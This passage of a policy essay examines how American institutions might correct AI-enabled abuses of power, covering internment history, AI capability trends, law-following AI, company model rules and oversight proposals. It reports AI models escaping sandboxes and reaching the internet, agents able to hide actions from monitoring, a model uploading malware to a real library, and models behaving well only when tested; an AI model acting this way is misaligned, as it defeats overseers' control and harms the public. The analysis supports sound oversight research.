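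Immigration enforcement best shows which tasks still need people, because the administration has had money, strong motivation and new software. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired the technology company Palantir to build a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking the cases, but the agency still needed officers to make the arrests. The government said that by January 2026 the agency had recruited 12,000 new officers and agents, more than doubling its force, with signing bonuses of up to $50,000. Its managers could therefore choose among volunteers, much as Bahrain's rulers chose their police. The president needed 12,000 more people to cooperate, out of a population of 340 million, and did not need most of the others to approve.

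## Whether Correction Can Come Before the Damage Is Permanent

While the government still needs thousands of willing people, most of its mistakes with AI will stay reversible, and correction will probably come, though delay will do harm. If that need shrinks, the speed of correction will matter much more. American institutions have sometimes taken decades to correct a grave mistake, as they did after the Second World War.

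### The internment of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066. The order let the army keep anyone it chose out of any area it named, and it did not mention Japanese Americans. A month later, with almost no debate, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's orders. By November the government held nearly all the Japanese Americans from the West Coast in ten inland camps.

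On 18 December 1944, the Supreme Court ruled on two challenges to the wartime removal and detention of Japanese Americans. Fred Korematsu had stayed near his home in California in defiance of army orders, and the Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three. Mitsuye Endo had asked a court in July 1942 to free her from a camp. The Court held unanimously that the government could not detain a citizen whose loyalty it did not dispute. The army had announced the day before the rulings that most of the prisoners could go home from January.

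By May 1944 the War Department had told Roosevelt that it saw no military reason to keep Japanese Americans away from the West Coast, but he waited until after the November election to let them return. A commission that Congress created in 1980 concluded that he had waited for political reasons. The election delayed correction because the policy was popular on the West Coast, whereas optimists expect elections to speed correction up.

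The government also hid evidence from the Court. In 1943 General John DeWitt, who had ordered the removal, wrote in his official report that no amount of time would have let the army tell loyal Japanese Americans from disloyal ones. The War Department rewrote the passage to suggest there had been too little time, and burned the earlier copies. In 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had spent part of her youth in the camps, found a surviving copy in the National Archives. Other files showed that Justice Department lawyers had doubted the army's claims. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983.

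In 1988 Congress apologised for the wartime internment of Japanese Americans and gave $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people received the money, so roughly a third of the prisoners had died too soon to get it. The Supreme Court repudiated its Korematsu ruling only in 2018, when Chief Justice John Roberts called it "gravely wrong" in a decision that upheld President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Rozenshtein cites both rulings as examples of judges deferring to presidents on national security. A 1971 law that forbids imprisoning citizens without an act of Congress probably does more than the Court's repudiation to prevent a repeat.

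Much of the damage to the prisoners was permanent by 1945, since many had sold farms and shops for a fraction of their value. But Americans could still change their minds, because the officials who ran the camps could not stop later judges and legislators from condemning them. People who fear lock-in worry about mistakes that would remove this ability.

### How long correction takes

The table compares several lags. The last two columns show how much longer the software tasks that AI can complete would become during each lag. In one column, task length keeps doubling every four months, roughly the recent pace on METR's measure, and in the other it doubles every seven months, the slower average METR found for 2019 to 2025.

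| Correction | Lag | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, from order to ruling (1952) | 55 days | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Emergency tariffs, from order to ruling (2025–26) | 10.5 months | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| New York's AI safety law, from bill to effect (2025–27) | 22 months | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| One House election to the next | 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
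| Telephone records, from Snowden's disclosure to the end of bulk collection (2013–15) | 29 months | 150-fold | 18-fold |
| Internment, from order to the end of exclusion (1942–44) | 34 months | 360-fold | 29-fold |
| Telephone records, from start to end (2001–15) | 14 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |
| Internment, from order to redress (1942–88) | 46 years | Too long to extrapolate | Too long to extrapolate |

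Several of these figures make the institutions look faster than they are. The tariff lag runs from April 2025, when Trump first imposed his "reciprocal" tariffs (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026), to the ruling, which left open whether importers would get refunds (Howe, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). California's AI law took about a year from bill to effect, but the governor had already vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A new House also cannot change a law on its own.

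If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in the two years between House elections, compared with about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months. Suppose AI systems can complete eight-hour tasks half the time at one election. By the next, they would manage tasks of about three working months at the same success rate on the faster trend, or about two working weeks on the slower one. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

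A 64-fold increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete does not make its owner 64 times as powerful. METR's measure requires a success rate of only 50%. An unlawful plan with ten steps that each worked half the time would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, and a failed step might leave evidence. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike the task of persuading a governor to cooperate. And officials would have to give an AI system permission to read tax files or control a weapon, however capable it is.

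Citizens could also lose their power suddenly. In the strike model, they kept some leverage until the output they could withhold was worth less than what the ruler would lose by giving in, and then they lost all of it. AI could therefore improve for years with little effect on politics, and then a small further improvement could have a large effect.

The growth figures are a better guide to how out of date a correction will be. Judges often decide a case about a government AI system after the agency has replaced it. New York's legislators passed their law in 2025 with that year's models in mind, but it will first apply to the models of 2027. A correction this late helps only if it also covers the newer system.

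### Which mistakes could become permanent

A long delay in correcting a mistake matters only if the mistake can become permanent in the meantime. Suppose a mistake has a 1% chance each month of becoming impossible to undo. A correction that takes 55 days would come too late about 2% of the time, one that takes two years about 21%, and one that takes fourteen years about 82%.

The chance that a bad law or contract will do permanent damage before it can be corrected is close to zero. Congress can repeal a law, and federal agencies can generally cancel a contract if they pay for the work already done. In the 1990s the federal government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch later removed most of the restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*,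 and encryption now protects online banking.

Some temporary powers last because nobody bothers to end them. Congress authorised military force after the September 11 attacks, and presidents were still relying on that law more than twenty years later. Congress could still repeal it, but its long life shows why emergency surveillance systems might also stay in place.

| Decision | How Americans could undo it | What could make it permanent |
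|---|---|---|
| A bad AI statute | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down | Very little, though a veto can delay repeal for years |
| A bad AI contract | The agency cancels it | Dependence on a single supplier |
| Publishing a dangerous model for anyone to download | Nobody can recall the copies | It is permanent at once |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Congress or a court orders officials to stop and delete the data | Officials use it against the people who would vote to end it |
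| Control of most computing power by one company | Congress or the courts break the company up, or rivals catch up | The owner becomes rich enough to block either |
| Automated forces loyal to one office | Another body takes back control of the software | Nobody else has the force to do it |

Publishing a dangerous model would be irreversible and might cause great harm, but it would give many people the same ability and would not keep any particular person in power.

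Control of computing power would be easier to undo than it first appears, because data centres stand in particular states and need electricity, and their owners have to keep buying new chips. The government has broken up dominant companies before, but slowly. It sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974, and the company split in 1984. During a case that long, a company with most of the world's computing power might use it to design better AI systems than anyone else's, and it could spend the profits on elections and lawyers.

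Automated forces are the clearest case of possible lock-in because every other means of correction depends on someone obeying an order to stop. If a president's robot soldiers obeyed only him, a ruling against him would have no effect unless another force could make him comply. He would still need people to supply fuel and spare parts, and they could refuse. So lock-in by force would require him to automate much of the supply chain as well as the soldiers, which is much harder.

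Hadshar gave Qureshi two reasons why a dictatorship with advanced AI might last longer than past ones. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single dominant state would have no rival to do either. Several dominant states might also use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world between them, though Hadshar does not know whether this is technically possible. Her first reason matters to anyone who wants America to win the AI race by a wide margin, because such a win would remove the pressure from rivals.

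### Fixed terms and fifty states

The American system makes a sudden lock-in difficult. A president's term ends at noon on 20 January even if nobody has held an election, and a president cannot postpone an election alone. States and counties run the voting, and they did so on time in 1864, during the Civil War, and in 1944. A president trying to stay in office illegally would therefore have to break the rules openly, on a date known in advance, so governors and judges could prepare. State and local governments also employ several times as many police officers as the federal government does, although the president commands the army and can take over the National Guard.

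Even so, lock-in has happened in American politics before. From 1890 southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. When Black residents of Alabama sued, the Supreme Court said in *Giles v. Harris* (1903) that it could not give them political relief and that they would have to seek it from the state's people or the federal government. Although the states held elections on schedule throughout and officials left office when their terms ended, one party governed most of the South until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965, about 75 years after the first of these laws.

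The southern states show that fixed terms limit individual officials, but a party or a group of companies can keep power as one official replaces another. Federalism helped protect the arrangement for decades, because southern members of Congress blocked federal laws against it. Federalism also helped end the arrangement, because Black Americans who moved north could vote there, and northern politicians wanted their support. An AI lock-in of the kind Hadshar describes, in which elections continue but the choice of candidates depends on a few companies, would look more like the southern case than like a coup, and the Constitution's fixed dates would do little against it.

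### The argument that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect plenty of time to correct mistakes. They think AI's effects will take decades, because companies have to turn better AI methods into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work before they can use those products. They are not predicting small effects, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies.

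Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electric generators did not show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around electricity. AI has also spread slowly where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

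The adoption figures partly support them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A global survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents. If adoption takes twenty years, Americans will vote in ten House elections in that time. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still thought that changes in people and organisations would set the pace. They described existing institutions as a source of stability that needs "serious reforms".

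Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for the economy as a whole, and it makes a rapid loss of economic leverage less likely, but it is weaker for the government's use of force. They explicitly leave out military AI, which is where an armed lock-in would begin. Average adoption rates can also mislead, since a president would need only a few agencies to adopt AI quickly. Some of the limits they describe are safety rules, such as the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. The executive branch enforces those rules, and a president might ignore such rules in his own agencies.

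In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan added that criminals and hostile states can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. An official who abuses an AI system is an intermediate case, because he needs an agency to install it but does not need it to work well for everyone. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the more general objection that although AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, this does not show that they will keep resembling those of earlier technologies. The data from 2024 to 2026 cannot settle that disagreement, since both sides expected a slow start.

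### Whether friction helps

The bureaucratic friction that Rozenshtein values as a possible protection against tyranny slows corrections as well as mistakes. If a mistake would become permanent in two years and a correction would take three, friction that doubled both times would still leave the correction too late. Friction helps only if it slows the mistake more than the correction. During World War II it slowed the correction more. The army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast in about eight months in 1942 but took 34 months to let them return.

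Even general slowness gives voters more time to correct a mistake, because elections come on fixed dates. If procurement rules and reluctant officials delay a dangerous system from 2027 to 2029, the 2028 presidential election falls in between. Congress and the courts, whose work has no such fixed dates, need delays that fall mainly on the steps that are hard to undo, such as giving software control of weapons.

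Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to invest in resilience, the ability of hospitals, power grids and other systems to withstand AI-enabled attacks. This requires Congress and many agencies to work together, and they think decades of accumulated veto points have left the United States bad at such ordinary policymaking. Emergency action by the president then looks attractive because it avoids these obstacles. Too many veto points can therefore weaken checks and balances, if frustrated voters and officials accept a president who bypasses those checks.

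### The training pauses of 2026

The fastest corrections of 2026 came from inside an AI company. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even on the faster trend, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow only about 6% in 11 days.

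OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before resuming training.

American institutions deserve some credit for these pauses. Hugging Face was free to report the July attack publicly, and the August pause came after it did. A senator was already investigating OpenAI when the September pause came. A company that expects subpoenas and lawsuits has more reason to stop training when something goes wrong. A free press and independent researchers also make incidents harder to hide. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

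But no court or official ordered the pauses, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart. It disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks later. The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

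The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an outside institution can correct a company's mistake. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane in March 2019 and did not let it return to service until the agency had approved Boeing's changes in November 2020. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing billions of dollars. The agency was slow, acting only after several other countries had grounded the plane, but the decision was not left to Boeing, which had the most to lose.

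The 2026 pauses were therefore mainly corrections by a company, made under some pressure from American institutions. They were useful and showed that people at OpenAI could still stop its systems. They do not show whether OpenAI would stop for six months if safety required it while its competitors kept training, and no AI law in force that autumn could have made it stop.

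## Whether AI Systems and New Rules Could Do the Checking

Some people agree with the sceptics that automation will remove many of the people who now stop unlawful orders, but think Americans can replace them in time. They propose AI systems that refuse to break the law, AI tools for Congress and the courts, and new rules about who may build and inspect the most powerful systems. So far, most of this exists only as proposals by legal scholars and rules that AI companies have written for themselves.

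### Law-following AI

The best-known proposal is *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four legal scholars, including Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. They argue that AI agents with government power should refuse illegal actions even when the officials using them insist. They contrast such agents with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever it expects the user to get away with it. A henchman would still avoid some crimes because getting caught would hurt its user, much as a careful drug smuggler obeys the traffic laws.

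AI models can now read statutes and court decisions directly, although scholars used to assume that programmers would have to translate laws into code one rule at a time. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an exam question supplies all the facts, whereas an AI agent inside a government department sees only the part of a plan that someone shows it. For example, matching a list of names with tax files looks innocent if nobody mentions that the names are political donors.

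The four scholars do not want agents to obey every law rigidly, and care much more that an agent refuses to commit murder or violate the Constitution than that it never jaywalks. They also want the agent to refuse before harm occurs, because suing the government afterwards is hard. In their example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the law allows suits only against a "person". In a state with strong legal immunity, he could not sue the state either.

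O'Keefe and colleagues would require an AI agent to pass a test of lawfulness before doing sensitive government work. They considered a simple ban on government AI but doubted it would be wise, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign governments would not adopt the same ban, and officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise the untrusted ones that companies build.

### Whose reading of the law

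When the law is clear, as it is in the 1998 ban on White House requests for audits, an AI system that follows the law can refuse to break it. But many of the important disputes of 2025 and 2026 were about unclear law, and somebody has to decide which interpretation the system follows.

An AI system could rely on its own judgement of what the law requires, but it might then reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it throughout the government. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the system predict what a court would decide, without counting the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. This approach fails for the many rules that bind the executive but never reach a court. Even when a case does reach a court, the answer can depend on which ruling the system predicts. In June 2025 three appeals judges let Trump keep the National Guard in Los Angeles, and in October 2026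 the same three ruled that the deployment had been unlawful. A system that predicted the first ruling would have helped with the deployment, while one that predicted the final ruling would have refused from the start.

An AI system can also be wrong to refuse an order. A system that followed the Supreme Court's 1935 precedent would have refused to process Trump's dismissals of independent commissioners, but the Court later decided he had the power to make them.

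A third option is for AI systems to follow the president's own reading of the law. Presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If AI systems had to accept these, a president with obliging lawyers could override most of their refusals. If Congress let the systems reject them, it might be intruding on the president's constitutional authority, a question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. The majority in *Slaughter* would probably sympathise with the president.

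Congress could compromise by requiring AI systems to accept the president's reading of the law unless the statute is clear or a court has already ruled against him. This rule would have stopped Nixon's list and the violations of specific court orders in detention cases. It would not have stopped the emergency tariffs or the first Guard deployment, which people had to challenge in court.

Any of these schemes would also make judges more powerful. A single trial judge's interpretation, even a mistaken one, could change the behaviour of every AI agent in the government on the same day. The four scholars suggest sending such disputes to three trial judges drawn at random from around the country, since Congress already assigns some election cases to three-judge panels.

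Law-following AI also cannot fill gaps in the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them faster or on a larger scale. A police officer may generally read a few strangers' public posts, and an AI system that obeyed every lawful order would read everyone's if an agency told it to.

### What AI companies tell their models

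Anthropic has gone furthest in writing a rule against helping people seize power. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) start from the same fact as the sceptics, that past seizures of power needed the help of many soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens. They want Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, quotes this passage with approval. The rule also covers requests from Anthropic itself.

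OpenAI's rules are closer to a promise about the company's own conduct. In the "red-line principles" of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It is wary of asking models to make broader judgements. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it explains that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

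Anthropic also restricts its customers. Its usage policy from 12 November 2026 forbids using Claude to arm drones and groups its rules against deceptive political campaigns in a new section, according to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*. When Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it. This rule would preserve human oversight, but a contract can change, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over two such restrictions.

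The models do not always follow the rules. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he would not claim Claude obeys its constitution "100 percent of the time". Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Someone caught the malware and removed it within an hour. The model arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions because it misunderstood its situation. A dishonest official could cause such a misunderstanding on purpose by telling a model that a real operation was an exercise.

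Most tests of this kind, including the simulated company closure described earlier, concern business fraud, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do for a president who called his plan a matter of national security. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also warns that a model might behave lawfully while it expects to be tested and stop once supervision weakens. The malware incident suggests that models do consider whether a situation is real.

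### How an official could get round a refusal

Whoever trains a model can train it not to refuse. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution at any time. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because the company still has much to learn. But he acknowledges that the American Constitution gets part of its power from being hard to amend. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. A government that wanted fewer refusals would presumably ask for a specialised model.

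O'Keefe and colleagues would answer that testing before deployment should catch this. Engineers would then have to remove the refusal secretly after the test, and one of them might report it. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that courts could invalidate regulations that a henchman wrote, and that the government could buy chips that run only certified agents.

The people who test AI systems would have to be people the president cannot dismiss, and since *Slaughter* that excludes most federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, is an obvious candidate. However, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that its head cannot exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him. The office therefore probably could not issue licences, but it could probably test systems and publish the results, and Congress could refuse to pay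 for systems that fail.

An official can also repeat an unlawful order after a model refuses it. If the model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 10% chance of complying each time.

| Chance of refusal per attempt | Order gets through within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
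| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

As in the Milgram-style tests, a program can discard an AI system's refusal and ask again. Even a very high refusal rate therefore gives little protection unless each refusal blocks further attempts or goes into a record that someone outside can read.

Copies of one model share its weaknesses too. A wording that persuades one copy to forge a document will probably persuade the rest, whereas 500 officials would not all fall for the same trick. The government could require systems from two developers to agree before it takes a sensitive action. If each system complied with an unlawful order 10% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would comply 1% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because developers use similar training data and methods and their systems would tend to make the same mistakes.

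Other critics worry that an AI able to block elected officials by refusing to help them would be an unelected power. An essay in Lawfare argues that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and questions Anthropic's authority to write one. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Claude's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official, but nobody voted on it.

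Law-following AI answers part of this objection because elected legislators wrote the laws. Refusing is also a smaller power than commanding, because if an AI system refuses a job, the president can give it to a person. This only works if the government keeps enough people to do the job. If an agency had automated a whole department, the software's refusal would be a veto, and a mistaken refusal could be dangerous. Participants in the 2025 workshop raised the case of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and leaves friendly soldiers exposed. Some also worried that giving AI agents legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

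### AI for Congress and the courts

Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws will not be enough if only the executive has superhuman AI, and that legislators and judges will need AI to oversee the executive. He thinks Americans should design the system on the assumption that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why the executive would otherwise gain more. The president can adopt a new tool and order everyone below him to use it, whereas Congress has 535 voting members, who tend to defend their parties before their institution. The executive also has far more work to automate. And AI is easier to centralise than human skill, because one office can control data centres and trained models much more easily than it can control millions of workers.

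The three scholars pose most of their ideas as questions for further research. They ask whether government AI systems could send congressional committees live reports, answer subpoenas automatically or alert Congress to abuses. A separate AI system might audit those systems without revealing secrets. AI could also help members negotiate and draft laws faster, though drafting is rarely what delays a bill. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, for example, needs Republican votes in the Senate, which software cannot provide.

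The courts might gain more, because much of their recent trouble came from the volume of cases. In the immigration cases, booking software could detect a judge's order against moving a detainee and block the transfer. An overworked or defiant officer would then at least have to override the block, which would leave a record. Outsiders can also do some of the checking without the government's permission, as Lawfare's researchers did when they used AI to search court records.

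AI could also let the executive act before a judge has time to respond. An agency might cancel 100,000 people's benefits overnight, and many of them would never sue. Faster research tools for judges would help a little, but a law that delayed the effect of automated decisions by a few weeks would probably help more.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest tools for inspectors general and whistleblowers that let an employee send evidence anonymously and untraceably. These tools would help only if an independent inspector received the evidence, and Trump has already dismissed many inspectors general.

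If Congress, the courts and the agencies they supervise all used one company's models, a hidden flaw in those models could mislead all three at once. This would be a common cause of failure, as in the earlier arithmetic. The branches would need to buy from different suppliers and have at least some staff who could check the models' answers.

### A model for the president

Rozenshtein's "oracle" sends the president's preferences down to every official. Jason DiNapoli, an army lawyer, thinks a model that sends information up to the president would change more. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), he imagines several specialised agents that each work on different government data and report to one system in the Oval Office. He asks whether John F. Kennedy would have consulted such a system during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing his advisers, and finds it easy to believe that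 a future president would. In a survey by the software company SAP, 44% of senior executives said they would let AI change a decision they had already planned.

DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a model. Most federal rules on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches might still restrict the data engineers could use. The Presidential Records Act probably covers some of the president's questions and the model's answers, and Congress could refuse to fund the model unless they were saved.

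Such records would help historians more than voters. The public cannot request a president's papers until five years after he leaves office, and courts have generally declined to review his record-keeping while he serves. A funding condition would be stronger if it gave a congressional committee access to the logs during his term, though he would claim executive privilege.

DiNapoli also asks how far the Constitution lets a president rely on AI. Some duties, such as deciding whether to sign a bill, belong to the president alone. If he let a model decide, or replaced cabinet secretaries with AI agents, someone could argue that he had given away powers he must exercise himself or filled offices without the Senate's consent. Proving that he let the model decide would be hard, because a president who always follows its advice looks the same from outside as one who agrees with it. Unlike a model,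 a cabinet secretary who loses an argument can resign and tell Congress why. DiNapoli adds that a model inclined to flatter its user could create an echo chamber "at the highest level of government".

### One national project or several developers

The remaining proposals concern the people and organisations around the AI.

| Rule | Human check it would replace or protect | What would have to pass |
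|---|---|---|
| Several competing developers | Staff and suppliers who can refuse or leave | Limits on mergers and exclusive government contracts |
| Shared control of a national project | Generals and officials who refuse orders | A federal charter for the project |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Colleagues who notice wrongdoing | A legal right to enter, inspect and report |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees who call a reporter or Congress | A ban on retaliation that covers contractors |
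| A share of power for the states | State officials who obstruct | A federal law that lets stronger state laws stand |

Competition among developers protects Americans better against a company seizing power than against a president doing so. If five firms have similar systems, none of them can easily dominate the rest, but a president can buy from whichever one refuses the fewest requests. Dubach's advice to keep several firms working in parallel therefore also needs a rule about government purchases. A single national project would reverse the risks, because no company would control the best system but the president might. It would also be easier to slow down, since it would have no domestic rival.

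If Congress created a project, it could start from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. That law took nuclear weapons work away from the army and gave it to five civilian commissioners, whom the president could remove only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commissioners had to keep a joint congressional committee "fully and currently informed". The committee was powerful for decades, but critics thought it had become too friendly to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss such commissioners at will, so a modern version would have to rely more on Congress.

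The charter could require several officials, including one who answers to Congress, to approve any change to the systems' instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think exclusive access to the best AI is one of the main ways a small group could take over, so the charter might also require the project to give Congress and the courts the same systems. Congress would have the most leverage before it approved the first large budget, because a president could veto any restrictions it passed later.

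### Inspectors, whistleblowers and the states

Outside evaluators would replace some of the colleagues who notice when something is wrong. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that companies can let outsiders in, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better model. It keeps its own inspectors at each nuclear power plant, pays them, and limits how long they stay so that they don't become too loyal to the people they inspect. An equivalent law for AI would need to let evaluators tell Congress what they found without the company's permission. Evaluators could still only report a problem, and someone else would have to order the company to stop.

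AI companies have sometimes made it costly for employees to speak out. In 2024 reporters found that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, a practice it then dropped. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would forbid companies from punishing staff who report AI dangers or violations of federal law, and would let those staff seek their jobs back and twice their lost pay. California's 2026 law already protects some employees who work on safety.

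Legal protection for people who expose unlawful plans would matter more as the number of employees falls. If it raised each person's chance of exposing a plan from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of five people would expose it would rise from about 5% to about 41%. A law could hardly raise the chance that much for five people who owe their careers to the president, but it might for engineers at a company. Federal employees have had legal protection since 1978, but their complaints can end up before a board whose members Trump has removed, so Congress would have to let employees go straight to a court.

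State governments could take over some of the checking that local officials now do when they obstruct federal orders. New York's new AI office will need staff who can test models themselves, or it will have to rely on what the companies tell it. States could also rely on the *Printz* ruling to refuse to connect their police and voter databases to federal AI systems. But state AI laws can help only if Congress leaves room for them, as Trahan's plan for a federal floor would.

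## What the Argument Shows in a Comparison With China

Few of these new checks exist yet. Many people who want the United States to lead in AI would say that the case for US leadership doesn't depend on them, because American institutions only have to correct mistakes better than China's do.

At present, it is easy to defend the claim that American checks are stronger than China's. Chinese voters cannot remove the country's leaders, and a Chinese newspaper that printed a leaked surveillance order would soon be shut down. Jason Jia-Xi Wu explains in *Techno-Federalism* (2025), a law review article on AI rules in both countries, that local governments in China control judges' salaries and appointments, while Communist Party groups inside the courts oversee promotions. A citizen can sue an agency but has no meaningful way to overturn its decision. Chinese companies also have less room to resist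 the government than American ones. By 2023, more than 92% of large Chinese companies had a Party cell, which supervises the board.

American importers asked judges to strike down Trump's main economic policy, his tariffs, but an importer in Shanghai could not do the same with Xi Jinping's. The United States' Freedom House score fell for 2025 but is still 81 out of 100, while China has scored 9 in recent years.

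### How China ended zero-Covid

China does change course, however, and sometimes quickly. From January 2020 its government tried to eliminate Covid-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine. The policy worked well at first, but the government made a mistake by keeping it after the much more infectious Omicron variant arrived and then dropping it without preparing.

By March 2022 Omicron was getting past the lockdowns. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, by the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023), recounts what Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. In March he said that "perseverance is victory". In May, with Shanghai locked down, he told the Party to struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. After that, local officials, who could best see the mistake, could look disloyal if they mentioned it, stocked up on fever medicine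 or added hospital beds, so hardly any did.

Pei thinks money and the failure of the lockdowns did most to change Xi's mind. Health spending rose by nearly 18% in 2022, and local governments paid most of it while their income from land sales collapsed. Xi also had less reason to keep zero-Covid after October, when a Party congress gave him a third term. The government relaxed some rules in November, and the first nationwide protests in more than thirty years began on 26 November. Pei believes the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Party newspaper, gives them more weight in the *South China Morning Post*'s *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*. The government has never openly admitted that the protests were a main reason.

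The government lifted nearly all restrictions on 7 December, eleven days after the protests began and nearly nine months after the March meeting. The Supreme Court took longer than that to strike down the emergency tariffs. But about 90% of China's population caught the virus within weeks, and many old people had not had enough vaccine doses. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews four national estimates of the extra deaths that winter, which range from 0.71 million to 1.87 million. It rates all four as having a high risk of bias. Without access to national death records, some researchers relied on obituaries and death-related internet searches. The official count was about 81,000 hospital deaths, and in February 2023 the leadership called its exit from zero COVID a miracle in human history.

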